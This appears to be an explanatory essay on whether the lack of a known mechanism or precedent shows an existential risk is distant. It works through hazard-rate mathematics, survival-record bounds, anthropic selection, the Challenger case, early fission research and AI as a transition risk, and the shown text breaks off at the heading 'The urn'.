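# Does the lack of a known mechanism or a recent precedent show that an existential risk is not near?

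## The argument and its hidden premise

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Nuclear war, engineered disease and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are among the candidates that researchers discuss most. People respond to nearly every new candidate by arguing that no existing technology could do it and nothing like it has happened, so it is unlikely to happen soon and can be set aside. This argument, called the dismissal in this report, is often sensible, since people have predicted many catastrophes that never came and nobody can prepare for all of them. Its strength depends on a premise that the people who use it rarely state.

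Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, made a short version of the argument in *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*, published in Scientific American in March 2017. He was responding to warnings about AI from Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates. Shermer thought that the doomsday stories depended on too many ifs and wrongly gave machines human drives and emotions, and that AI had developed more slowly than people predicted. He argued that AI's gradual development over the decades and the "zero percent historical success rate of apocalyptic predictions" meant there was "plenty of time" to build fail-safe systems.

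The failure of every doomsday prediction so far is less informative than it looks, if only because nobody would be left to record a correct one. But Shermer did not argue that AI could never be dangerous, and he wanted fail-safes. He argued only that there was time to build them, because AI progress had been gradual and would stay gradual for long enough.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had answered this kind of reasoning four years earlier, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He argued that humanity has survived natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes for hundreds of thousands of years, so they are unlikely to destroy it in the next hundred. But humans are now creating new kinds of threat that they have no track record of surviving. Shermer counts all failed prophecies together, while Bostrom separates hazards by type and finds almost no record for new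 technologies. A record this short is weak evidence in both directions, since humanity also has no history of succumbing to these threats.

### Definitions

The definition of existential risk goes back to Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which sorted risks by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. Bostrom reserved the term for risks that are both global and terminal. It covers a permanent collapse of civilisation, even if some people survive, but not a conventional world war or a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan, because humanity could recover from either.

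Bostrom also defines "risk", when the facts are uncertain, as the best estimate that people can make with the knowledge they have. Before the first atomic test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. This turned out to be physically impossible, but he still counts it as a risk at the time because nobody could yet be sure. "Unlikely" in the dismissal must likewise mean unlikely given what people know now.

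A mechanism is a sequence of physical and technical steps by which a hazard could come about. In the sequence that Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) sketch for AI in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a hazardous process has real-world effects, the effects spread, attempts to intervene fail, a civilisation-scale catastrophe follows, and recovery fails too. Each transition requires separate evidence. They concede that many AI scenarios depend on capabilities that nobody has yet demonstrated.

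"No known mechanism" can therefore mean that one step is missing from a pathway people otherwise understand well, or that there is only a worry, with no pathway described at all. Shermer's complaint about the string of ifs has force against any single pathway, since one failed step stops it. But as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, blocking one pathway settles the overall risk only after someone has checked the others.

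A precedent is a past occurrence of the hazard, or of something similar enough to count as evidence about it. Human extinction has no precedent in the strict sense, so milder events and the fates of other species have to serve instead. Bostrom notes that impacts by small meteors help in estimating the odds of a large one, but that most of the serious existential risks have nothing comparable. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), reviewing the field in *Extinction of the human species*, lists five mass extinctions over the last 500 million years and concludes that human extinction would in every case require events that were either historically very improbable or entirely unprecedented. Practically every proposed existential risk therefore lacks a recent precedent, so that lack alone does little to distinguish near risks from remote ones.

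The last term is the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate, drawn from the long survival of the genus *Homo*, that natural causes have less than one chance in 870,000 of extinguishing humanity in a given year. If a yearly rate *h* stays constant, the chance of the event within *T* years is

1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*,

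which is close to *h* × *T* when the result is small. At one in 870,000 a year, a century comes to about one chance in 8,700. If the rate changes from year to year, the chance is instead

1 − (1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂)…(1 − *h*_*T*),

where *h*₁ is the rate in the coming year, *h*₂ the rate in the year after, and so on. Every rate in that product lies in the future. The record bears on past rates, and it says something about the product only if the future rates resemble them.

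### The argument in steps

Scepticism about AI risk appears constantly in newspapers and interviews and seldom in scholarly journals, as Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, observe. Their remedy was to take three popular arguments and write each out as numbered premises, without pinning the whole of any argument on a particular critic. The dismissal is not among their three, and it reaches well beyond AI, but the same treatment suits it:

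1. No known technology could cause the hazard.
2. Nothing like it has happened, at least recently.
3. What has prevented it so far will stay as it is.
4. So the hazard is unlikely to arise soon.
5. So people can set it aside.

In ordinary speech, people usually skip from the first two steps of the argument to the fourth. Andrew Ng, then a vice president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, compared fear of AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars before anyone has set foot there. Shermer quotes Ng's remark with approval in his *Scientific American* column. The comparison relies on a belief about how fast people will settle Mars, which Ng did not need to state because nobody expects the planet to be crowded within a lifetime. A similar belief about how fast another technology will develop might be false.

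Step 4 does not follow without step 3, because steps 1 and 2 describe the present and the past, while step 4 is about the future. In 1930 no known technology could destroy a city with a single bomb and nothing of the kind had ever happened, but fifteen years later an atomic bomb destroyed Hiroshima.

With step 3, the argument is respectable. If today's technology cannot produce the hazard and nothing relevant will change during the period in question, the hazard will not arise in that period. The argument also works with a weaker version of step 3, that things will change too slowly to matter, which is roughly what Shermer had in mind. Step 3 is the constancy assumption: the features of the world that have prevented a hazard will persist.

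For some hazards, there is good evidence for step 3. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, astronomers have worked out the trajectories of 95 percent of asteroids more than a kilometre wide, and the estimated chance of one that size hitting Earth in the coming century is 1 in 120,000. Asteroid orbits do not depend on what people invent. But even when a natural hazard stays constant, human vulnerability to it can change. ÓhÉigeartaigh relays a warning that the survival record of early humans does not account for the fragilities of modern civilisation. Where a hazard depends on a new technology, step 3 becomes a forecast that nobody will supply the missing piece in time, which is usually what is in dispute.

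In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI risk into premises and conclusions. Of 1,943 conclusions, 76 percent rested on at least one premise that the speaker never stated. The figure covers both pessimists and optimists, so it reflects how people talk rather than a fault particular to sceptics.

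The most common optimistic line on existential risk in the same data, shared by ten speakers, comes very close to the dismissal. Current AI progress is narrow and gradual, general intelligence may require major new breakthroughs, and so a catastrophe is "not imminent or credible". The missing link is that the breakthroughs will not come soon. (The entry merges ten people's reasoning, and some of them may have supplied it.)

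Koçak and colleagues also measured what the two sides disagree about on existential risk. Claims about present facts made up 38.6 percent of the premises but only 19.0 percent of the root disagreements, while forecasts made up 10.7 percent of the premises and 25.7 percent of the root disagreements. If that pattern holds outside one podcast, the dispute is seldom about what exists today and mostly about step 3 and the causal beliefs behind it.

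### Three conclusions that people run together

Someone who accepts that a hazard has no known mechanism and no recent precedent might conclude any of the following:

- There is no reason to expect the hazard soon.
- There is reason to expect the hazard not to come soon.
- People may ignore the hazard.

All three appear together in *Large Language Models and Generative AI* (2024), a report by a committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British parliament. The committee wrote that AI systems capable of posing an existential risk "do not yet exist" and that experts disagreed about the long term. It judged it almost certain that no existential risk would materialise within three years, and highly likely that none would within a decade. It advised that the government had a duty to monitor all eventualities but must not let this distract it from opportunities and from more limited,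 immediate risks.

The claim that there is no reason to expect the hazard soon is by far the easiest to defend, because it only describes the available evidence. A defender has to show that the existing arguments for an early arrival are weak, which takes very little knowledge of the subject. Someone with no idea whether a missing invention is five or fifty years away can honestly make this claim.

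That same person cannot claim to have reason to expect the hazard *not* to come soon. Ignorance does not support the prediction that the hazard rate will stay low for the whole period. That prediction requires evidence about how far off the missing piece is and how fast people are closing the distance. The House of Lords committee had a little of this evidence. Some surveys it cited put the chance of human-level AI by 2035 at 10 percent, which fits with "highly likely not" within a decade. Most of its other evidence on the point concerned the gap between current systems and dangerous ones, not how quickly that gap might shrink. Elsewhere in its report, the committee conceded that no warning indicators existed for a rapid and uncontrollable escalation of capabilities.

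Ignoring the hazard needs further justification, because even a well-supported low probability doesn't settle how bad the outcome would be, what precautions would cost or whether early work would help. It also doesn't settle the lead time, the interval between the discovery of a workable mechanism and the arrival of the hazard. Waiting may do little harm if the lead time is long, but if it is short, the discovery may come too late to serve as a warning. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of extinction from engineered pathogens over the coming century at 1 in 30, an estimate ÓhÉigeartaigh reports alongside much lower ones. A reader who accepts Ord's number should not expect the event to happen, but hardly anyone would call that chance small enough to ignore.

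None of this shows that any particular hazard is near. Concluding that people must act because the dismissal has a gap is a mere possibility argument, which draws a practical conclusion from the bare fact that something could happen. Like the dismissal, it lacks an estimate of the hazard rate.

### How soon is soon

"Soon" also needs to mean a specific length of time, because the same hazard can be negligible over one period and serious over another. In the House of Lords debate on the committee's report, one speaker said that a three-year assurance was not very reassuring for those who hoped to live longer than that.

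To test the dismissal, the table shows what different hazard rates imply over three, 20 and 100 years. The House of Lords committee used the three-year horizon, which for its report ends in February 2027. The 20-year horizon comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell's evidence to the same inquiry. He said that current language models lacked important abilities, including long-term planning, but he could not say with any certainty that researchers would need more than 20 years to fix this. Ord's estimate and the asteroid figure both cover 100 years.

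| Yearly hazard rate | Within 3 years | Within 20 years | Within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000, constant | 0.03% | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| 1 in 1,000, constant | 0.3% | 2.0% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 100, constant | 3.0% | 18% | 63% |
| Zero for 10 years, then 1 in 100 | 0% | 9.6% | 60% |

The bottom row is a problem for the dismissal. It describes a hazard that cannot occur until a certain invention arrives, ten years from now. The dismissal is exactly right over three years, but over twenty it misses a chance of nearly one in ten. Throughout the first decade, the record is the same as it would be if the rate stayed at zero forever.

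## What a record without catastrophe can show

Suppose for now that the constancy assumption holds, so that a hazard has the same rate, *μ*, all the time. Divide each year into *n* short intervals, each with a chance *μ*/*n* of the event. The chance of getting through *t* years is then (1 − *μ*/*n*)^(*nt*), and as the intervals shrink this approaches

e^(−*μt*),

where e is about 2.718. For small rates the result is nearly the same as (1 − *h*)^*T*, with *μ* in place of *h*.

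If a type of catastrophe occurs at an average rate of 1 in 100 a year, there is a 37 percent chance of a century without one, but only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of a thousand years without one. A thousand years without a catastrophe would therefore be strong evidence against a rate that high, but almost no evidence against a rate of 1 in 100,000 a year, which would produce such a record 99 percent of the time. So a record without catastrophe gives an upper bound on the rate, and the bound falls as the record gets longer.

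### Two hundred thousand years

The estimate of one in 870,000 that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites for natural extinction comes from *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019). Snyder-Beattie and colleagues wanted a figure that covered all natural hazards, including any that nobody has identified. Adding up the known hazards would have missed those, so they asked which extinction rates fit the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, an age that comes from fossils in Ethiopia.

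They compare the chance of surviving 200,000 years at a given extinction rate with the chance at a baseline rate of 1 in 100 million a year, at which survival is almost certain. The ratio of the two chances, called the relative likelihood, is 1 in 10 for a rate of 1 in 87,000 a year and one in a million for a rate of 1 in 14,000. They conclude that the yearly chance of natural extinction is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000.

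A relative likelihood of 1 in 10 measures how much the record should change someone's opinion about whether the true rate is that high. It is not a 10 percent chance that the rate is that high, because that chance also depends on what the person believed before seeing the record. Turning the bound into a single best estimate takes further assumptions, such as those behind Laplace's rule of succession.

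The bound gets tighter if the record starts earlier. Fossils from Morocco suggest that our species may be 315,000 years old. A record that starts at the split from the Neanderthals covers 588,000 years, and one that starts with the genus *Homo* covers about two million. Only the two-million-year record gives a bound of 1 in 870,000.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues checked these bounds against evidence that does not depend on human survival. The highest estimate they cite for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about 1 in 560,000 a year for a typical species. The median hominin species lasted about 620,000 years in the fossil record, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps. There have been 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, even counting the lesser ones. All of this is easily consistent with an annual natural extinction rate below 1 in 87,000.

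It fits the figure of 1 in 870,000 less well, since the highest mammal estimate exceeds that figure. The figure also depends on counting the survival of the genus as the survival of humanity, although several species in the genus died out. The looser bounds are safer to rely on and are already low. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance of natural extinction in a century is about 0.12 percent.

### Eighty years

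People have lived with nuclear weapons for about eighty years without a nuclear exchange. We can apply the same one-in-ten standard to this record. The rate with a relative likelihood of 1 in 10 is 2.3/*t*, where 2.3 is the natural logarithm of 10 and *t* is the length of the record. For eighty years, that is 2.9 percent a year. A hazard with that rate has a 94 percent chance of occurring within a century.

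| Quiet record | Rate with relative likelihood 1 in 10 | Rate with relative likelihood 1 in a million | Chance within a century at the 1-in-10 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 years | 2.9% a year | 17% a year | 94% |
| 200,000 years | 1 in 87,000 a year | 1 in 14,000 a year | 0.12% |
| 315,000 years | 1 in 137,000 a year | 1 in 23,000 a year | 0.07% |
| 588,000 years | 1 in 255,000 a year | 1 in 43,000 a year | 0.04% |
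| 2 million years | 1 in 870,000 a year | 1 in 140,000 a year | 0.01% |

The 94 percent is an upper limit, not an estimate of the risk. It is the highest risk that eighty years without a catastrophe do not rule out by this standard. A rate of one in a million a year would make such a record about ten times more likely than the rate behind the 94 percent would.

The record does little to distinguish between more moderate rates. Eighty years without a catastrophe have a 45 percent chance of occurring if the hazard is 1 in 100 a year, and a 92 percent chance if it is 1 in 1,000. The record is therefore only about twice as likely at the lower rate, even though the risk over a century is 63 percent at the higher rate and less than 10 percent at the lower one.

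Eighty years without nuclear war are strong evidence against extreme pessimism. If the chance of nuclear war were 50% in every five-year period, the chance of avoiding it for eighty years would be about 1 in 65,000.

How reassuring a record is depends on how far ahead people want to look. By the one-in-ten standard, a quiet record of any length cannot rule out a 90 percent chance of the event over an equally long period ahead. Ruling out even a 1 percent chance takes a record about 230 times as long as the period ahead. For the next century, that means 23,000 quiet years, which is longer than agriculture has existed.

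Rare natural hazards also lack recent precedents, but people don't conclude that they have gone away. A recent estimate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite puts volcanic eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres at one every 17,000 years, whereas an older estimate was one every 1.1 million years. If the recent estimate is right, there was a 75 percent chance that the roughly 5,000 years of written history would contain no such eruption, and the chance of one in any given century is about 1 in 170.

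The most severe eruption of the past two million years happened 74,000 years ago at Toba in Sumatra. Geologists know about it because the ash and the crater are still there, but a new technology has no older precedents to find.

These eruptions are more frequent than the upper bound of 1 in 87,000 for extinction. If both figures are right, at most about one in five eruptions can be fatal to the species. The evidence from Toba suggests the share is lower. Some researchers think the human population shrank drastically at the time, but others dispute this. Archaeologists have found that communities in South Africa thrived before and after the eruption.

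### Safe flights and eroded seals

In the 1980s, NASA made a serious mistake in judging the space shuttle's safety from a short record. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report on the Challenger accident, Richard Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that, at the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

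Before Challenger broke up in January 1986, shuttles had flown 24 times without losing a crew. Even if the risk had been 1 in 11 per flight, there would have been about a one-in-ten chance of 24 safe flights, so by a one-in-ten standard the record could not rule out a risk that high. To support the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 by the same standard, from flights alone, NASA would have needed about 230,000 consecutive safe flights.

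*Shuttle Risk Progression*, a later NASA study, reconstructed the risk of the early shuttle flights from 30 years of experience. According to collectSPACE, a space history and news site, it put the risk at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine missions and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16. At those odds, the chance of the 24 safe flights that preceded the Challenger disaster was only about 7 percent. Either NASA had been lucky or the study somewhat overstates the risk, but the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 still looks optimistic, and the managers' figure looks absurd.

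The managers also had better evidence than a count of safe returns. Some boosters had come back with their rubber seals, called O-rings, partly eaten away by hot gas. The design allowed for no such erosion. Officials claimed a safety factor of three because the erosion had gone only a third as deep as the cut that made a ring fail in a test. Feynman compared this to a bridge with a beam cracked a third of the way through, whose design has failed even though the bridge has not collapsed.

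He also compared the reasoning to Russian roulette, where surviving one shot gives little assurance about the next. The comparison is slightly unfair to NASA. Unlike a roulette player, NASA did not already know the odds, so each safe return was a little evidence of safety. But the eroded seals were much stronger evidence of danger, and officials still treated those flights as successes.

NASA officials could have used a longer record. The range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for mature designs, and that special care might bring it below 1 in 100. The officials set these numbers aside because the rockets had carried no crew, then cited the past success of crewed flight as evidence for their own figure.

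In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after foam from the fuel tank struck it. Foam had come off on earlier flights without causing a disaster. Steven Wallace, a member of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, told reporters that this history might have led to "success-based optimism" (The Washington Times, 2003). The record was also incomplete, since NASA had filmed only 70 of its 113 launches. The board listed "reliance on past success as a substitute for sound engineering practices" among the causes.

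The second step of the dismissal, that nothing like the hazard has happened, can lead to the same error. If people count only catastrophes, a year with a near miss looks the same as a year when nothing went wrong.

### Records that only survivors can keep

Some researchers doubt that even 200,000 years of survival shows much, because of a selection effect. If humanity had died out, nobody would be here to examine the record, so every observer finds a past without extinction, however dangerous the world is. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) called the possible histories hidden by this selection effect the "anthropic shadow" and argued that the effect leads people to underestimate the most destructive hazards.

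Their simplest model has one period of time, a chance *P* that a catastrophe occurs in it, and a chance *Q* that humanity survives the catastrophe. Among the histories that still contain people at the end, the share with a catastrophe is

*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*).

If *P* is 1/2 and *Q* is 1/10, that share is 1/11, so the true chance is 5.5 times what survivors see in their past. As *Q* approaches zero, this factor grows without limit, and the paper concludes that people should have no confidence in historical estimates for events that would certainly kill everyone.

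Ćirković and colleagues limited the claim to hazards whose frequency people estimate largely from traces on Earth. Supernovae are on their list, but astronomers can also observe them in other galaxies, which reduces the bias. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, had already tried to avoid the bias by using data on when planets form. They derived a bound of about one sterilising event per billion years for a habitable planet, without relying on Earth's survival.

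Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested their own bound against the same worry. They supposed that after *Homo sapiens* appears, people have to reach a further stage, such as writing or science, before anyone can examine the record. They then asked what a 200,000-year record shows to someone who takes it as given that this stage came before extinction. They tried four models of when it arrives:

- by chance, at a constant rate;
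- by chance, at a rate that rises over time, as it might with a growing population;
- after several chance steps in sequence;
- after a fixed amount of time.

If the extinction rate is constant, the bias stays small however slowly observers tend to appear. At worst, the bound of 1 in 87,000 loosens to about 1 in 53,000, and the bound of 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000. The bias stays small because a high extinction rate leaves little time for a long record to build up. If extinction typically came after 1,000 years and science after a million, the few populations that reached science would typically have done so within about 1,000 years, so their scientists would see only a short record of survival.

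The bias becomes severe only if early observers are almost impossible. If science always took 200,000 years to develop, every scientist would find at least that much history behind them whatever the extinction rate, so the record could not be used to estimate that rate. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider this implausible. Under the rising-rate or many-step models, the bias could reconcile the record with a true rate of 1 in 14,000 only if the chance of observers emerging within 10,000 years were less than one in a trillion. Human development also evidently did not follow a fixed timetable. They note that art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa from as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

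In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024) argues that no correction was needed, because what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, not on whether they could have had different evidence. He imagines Jack on Earth and Jill on Mars, where life faces no danger. Both study Earth's geology and find the same eruptions, none of them fatal. Jill would have existed whatever happened on Earth, so she can estimate the eruption rate as anyone would estimate the bias of a coin from a long run of flips. Jack knows everything relevant that Jill knows, and the fact that he is Jack has no bearing on how often volcanoes erupt, so he should reach the same estimate.

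On this account, the factor of 5.5 describes what survivors should expect to find in their past if they already know that *P* is 1/2. Jack instead has to infer *P* from what he finds, including his own survival. Over twenty periods, with *Q* at 1/10, the chance of surviving is about 6 in a million if *P* is 1/2 and about 18 percent if *P* is 1/11. A long survival is therefore strong evidence for the lower value. Thomas shows that this exactly cancels the apparent bias, so with a long enough record the observed frequency is a good guide to the true one.

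He makes the same criticism of the four models. They take the arrival of observers as given, and so leave out humanity's long survival up to that point, which is evidence of a low extinction rate. Once the calculation includes that survival, the timing of observers affects the likelihood of every extinction rate equally and cancels out. The original bounds then hold under all four models, even the one with a fixed timetable.

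Thomas's argument depends on a claim that philosophers dispute. He holds that people should match their beliefs to known chances in their ordinary situation, knowing who they are, and should not start from an imagined state in which they might be anyone. Jessica Taylor, in *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math*, worked through a Cold War example under two leading rules for reasoning about one's own existence. Under one, people reason as if they were a random observer in the actual world. Under the other, they also give extra weight to worlds with more observers.

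In her example, the Cold War had either a 99 percent or a 10 percent chance of causing extinction, with both equally likely at the outset. People alive afterwards should favour the lower risk by 90 to 1 under both rules. The numbers are invented, but the agreement between the rules does not depend on them.

A similar dispute concerns the origin of life. The physicist Brandon Carter argued that life on Earth is not evidence of how easily life begins, since observers could only find themselves on a planet where it had begun. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) describes Whitmire's reply that Earth was a typical planet of its kind before life began, and that what happened here therefore counts as evidence. But it is a single data point, so it supports only weak inferences.

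Thomas's argument seems stronger, which slightly strengthens the case for dismissal. If he is right, we should not discount failed prophecies of doom just because nobody would be left to record a correct one. But Bostrom's objection to grouping the failed prophecies together still stands.

Humanity's long survival provides little evidence about new hazards. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say that their bound covers only risks that have stayed constant or declined over human history. If the rate varied, the calculation limits its average over the whole record, and a sharp rise in the last century would barely change a 200,000-year average. The bound still gives a rough check on natural hazards that modern life has made worse. For a natural disease to pose an annual extinction risk above 1 in 1,000, modern conditions must have raised the natural risk at least 14-fold.

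The paper gives a rougher calculation for nuclear war. President Kennedy put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at "somewhere between one out of three and even". If we assume, for illustration, that one nuclear war in a thousand would cause human extinction, the risk of extinction that year was more than four times the bound of 1 in 14,000.

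## The assumption that the world stays the same

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues could put a low ceiling on natural extinction because they assumed that its rate had stayed constant or fallen. To see what that assumption involves, it helps to treat a hazard rate as the result of circumstances:

*μ*(*t*) = *f*(*x*₁(*t*), *x*₂(*t*), *x*₃(*t*), …).

Each *x* is a feature of the world at time *t*, and *f* turns the features into a yearly rate. The constancy assumption is that, throughout the period in question, every feature that has kept the rate low will stay within the range it had while the record built up. Features that are not inputs to *f* can change without violating this assumption. The dismissal also holds if relevant features change in ways that cancel out, but someone then has to argue that they will.

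The risk from hazards that people could cause depends partly on what people know, what the harmful act costs, how many people can do it, what those people want, how connected the world is, and what defences exist. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), points out that an atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make, and that only nine states have nuclear weapons. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, calculates that the energy of a one-kilotonne explosion would cost roughly $50,000 as wholesale electricity, so energy is not the obstacle. A cheap way to make the plutonium or uranium would therefore greatly raise the risk, even if bombs worked exactly as they do now.

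Motives can also shift while the weapons stay the same. By the mid-1960s both superpowers could be fairly sure of being able to strike back after an attack, largely because they had missiles on submarines that an enemy could not expect to find. Before then, according to Bostrom, American war plans had leaned more towards striking first in a crisis. An easy way of tracking submarines would bring back the incentive to strike first. Changes in connections and defences matter most for disease. Modern transport can carry a natural infection further than it would once have gone, and Nielsen notes that whether something can start a pandemic depends partly on which antibodies people can already make.

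### A chain reaction that ran down

In 1940 many people had heard that physicists were splitting uranium atoms, and some feared that the samples at Columbia University might blow up New York. Harrington (1940) told them in a Scientific American article, *Don't Worry—It Can't Happen*, that an experiment in Paris had ruled this out.

When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases a few more neutrons, which may split other nuclei. Let *k* be the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. If *k* is below 1, each generation is smaller than the last, and a single fission leads to 1/(1 − *k*) fissions in all, or five at *k* = 0.8. If *k* is above 1, the generations grow. At *k* = 1.1, one fission leads to nearly 14,000 fissions in the hundredth generation alone.

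Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris put uranium in a tank of water with a neutron source at the centre, and compared the number of neutrons with and without the uranium. They found that *k* was below 1. Harrington wrote that the reaction "runs down and stops like an unwound clock". According to the article, this happened because the new neutrons moved too fast to split many other nuclei.

That account was incomplete. Slow neutrons are much better at splitting the rare isotope uranium-235, and water slows neutrons. But the hydrogen in ordinary water also absorbs too many of them, according to the annotations to Harrington's article on Fermat's Library, a site where readers comment on scientific papers. Heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, and very pure graphite both slow neutrons while absorbing far fewer. With either as the moderator, the material that slows the neutrons,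 *k* can rise above 1 even in natural uranium, which makes a reactor possible.

The other way was to enrich the uranium. Fewer than one in a hundred atoms of natural uranium are uranium-235. If engineers concentrate that isotope enough, fast neutrons can also sustain the reaction, so a bomb needs no moderator.

The French physicists had warned that their result might hold only for the conditions of their experiment. Harrington passed the warning on, then added that "most scientists agreed that it was very likely true in general". The physicists were already trying to change those conditions by working with heavy water. When Germany invaded France that year, two members of the team escaped to England with the world's entire supply, 185 kilograms.

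### Three ways the inference can hold

Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote *Anthropic Shadow*, discusses the episode in a blog post also titled *Don’t Worry – It Can’t Happen*. He considers the article an honest account of what people knew, but thinks the mistake is common. Good evidence that something does not happen under known conditions does not by itself carry over to other conditions. He says such an inference can still hold in three cases: nobody can change the conditions, the result extrapolates smoothly, or the impossibility concerns the risk itself.

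Nobody can change the laws of physics or, for most practical purposes, the orbits of large asteroids. But the Paris team had chosen its own water and uranium, so other people could choose differently. Sandberg argues that engineers change conditions on purpose, so the natural state of a material is a poor guide to what technology can do with it. Nielsen adds that random processes go through the possible arrangements of matter extremely slowly, while someone who understands a material can search for the dangerous arrangement. Anyone who relies on fixed conditions therefore has to know what the result depends on and show that people can't change any of it.

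Smooth extrapolation failed in 1940 because a chain reaction has a threshold. Raising *k* from 0.8 to 0.9 increases the total from five fissions to ten, and raising it to 0.95 increases the total to 20. These totals are all small, but at *k* = 1 the formula has no finite answer. Someone who had only the totals might have expected them to keep rising by small amounts, while someone who had the formula would have seen the danger at once. Extrapolation is therefore much safer for people who have a good theory of the process and can rule out a threshold in the range they care about.

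Harrington's argument is fairly strong on relevance. A fission bomb needs a chain reaction, so if no arrangement of uranium could sustain one, there could be no such bomb. But the experiment had not shown that no arrangement could. Sandberg presents relevance as an alternative to the other two conditions, but it works better as an extra requirement, because an impossibility has to be real as well as relevant. His example of an irrelevant one is the claim that AI systems will always hallucinate, meaning that they will sometimes state falsehoods confidently. Even if that is true, it does not make them safe, since people do the same and can be dangerous.

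### What the record is worth before the technology exists

Suppose a hazard needs a technology that nobody has invented. One person thinks that the technology, once it arrives, will bring a 10 percent chance of catastrophe every year, while another thinks the yearly chance will be one in a million. Both must still agree that the catastrophe could not have happened yet.

People update on evidence by multiplying the weight they give each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescaling the weights so that they add up to 1. Here, the record of two hundred thousand quiet years has a probability of exactly 1 under both hypotheses, so it leaves the weights and the disagreement unchanged, just as a record of two quiet years would.

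Our record of survival is evidence about the risk from a technology only from the time the technology arrives. If it has existed for 80 years and the hazard rate is 0.1 percent a year, the probability of surviving that long is e^(−0.08), or about 0.92.

| Time the technology has existed | Factor at 0.1% a year | Factor at 1% a year | Factor at 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet invented | 1 | 1 | 1 |
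| 10 years | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 80 years | 0.92 | 0.45 | 0.0003 |

Someone who sees a 10 percent chance that a hazard has a rate of 0.1 percent a year, and a 90 percent chance that it is impossible, should still put that first chance at 9.3 percent after 80 years without the event. If the suspected rate were 1 percent a year, the chance should fall to 4.8 percent. If the technology that would create the hazard does not exist yet, the chance should stay at 10 percent in both cases.

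The same reasoning applies to any other relevant change. Eighty years ago, one country had a handful of atomic bombs. By 1986 there were about 70,000 warheads, mostly held by two rivals. A year without nuclear war in the late 1940s is therefore weak evidence about the danger of the 1986 arsenal, and people who cite all eighty years as one record assume that the differences don't matter much.

Nielsen describes an imaginary planet where the absence of past fires would be no evidence of safety. Its atmosphere is carbon dioxide, which normally puts fires out, and its sand is made of magnesium grains with a thin protective coating. Its inhabitants have never seen a fire. But with a little oxygen and an intense spark, they could ignite the sand, which would burn hot enough to break down the carbon dioxide and release more oxygen. They would have no precedent for such a fire and would know of no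 mechanism for it until they learned enough chemistry, after which starting one would be easy.

### State risks and transition risks

The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* credits Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* with the distinction between state risks and transition risks, also called step risks. A state risk comes from being in a certain condition and adds up over time. For example, an asteroid is more likely to have hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A transition risk comes from moving into a new condition, and its total size does not generally depend on how long the move takes.

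Sandberg drew the difference in *Survivorship curves and existential risk*. On a graph of humanity's chance of survival with a logarithmic scale, a state risk appears as a steady downward slope and a transition risk as a sudden drop. If *w* is the chance of getting through the transition and *μ* is a constant state risk, the chance of surviving *T* years that include the transition is

*w* × e^(−*μT*).

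A transition with a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe (*w* = 0.9) lowers the chance of survival as much as 105 years at a state risk of 0.1 percent a year does.

Each quiet year under a state risk gives a little evidence about how large the risk is, but the years before a transition give none, because the factor is 1 whatever the value of *w*. Even a successful transition is only one trial. The dismissal is therefore strongest against an old state risk and weakest against a transition that lies ahead. The EA Forum page calls AI perhaps the clearest example of a step risk. According to the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom judged the state risks of waiting for advanced AI to be low compared with the step risk of building it. Whether or not he was right, years without advanced AI are not evidence of how dangerous its arrival would be.

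One technology can bring both transition risk and state risk. The worry that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere was about a transition risk that lasted only moments. The nuclear arsenals that followed are a state risk, and people have been exposed to it ever since. Sandberg expects new dangerous technologies to add more state risk, which would make the survival curve steeper, possibly with some sudden drops.

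### The urn

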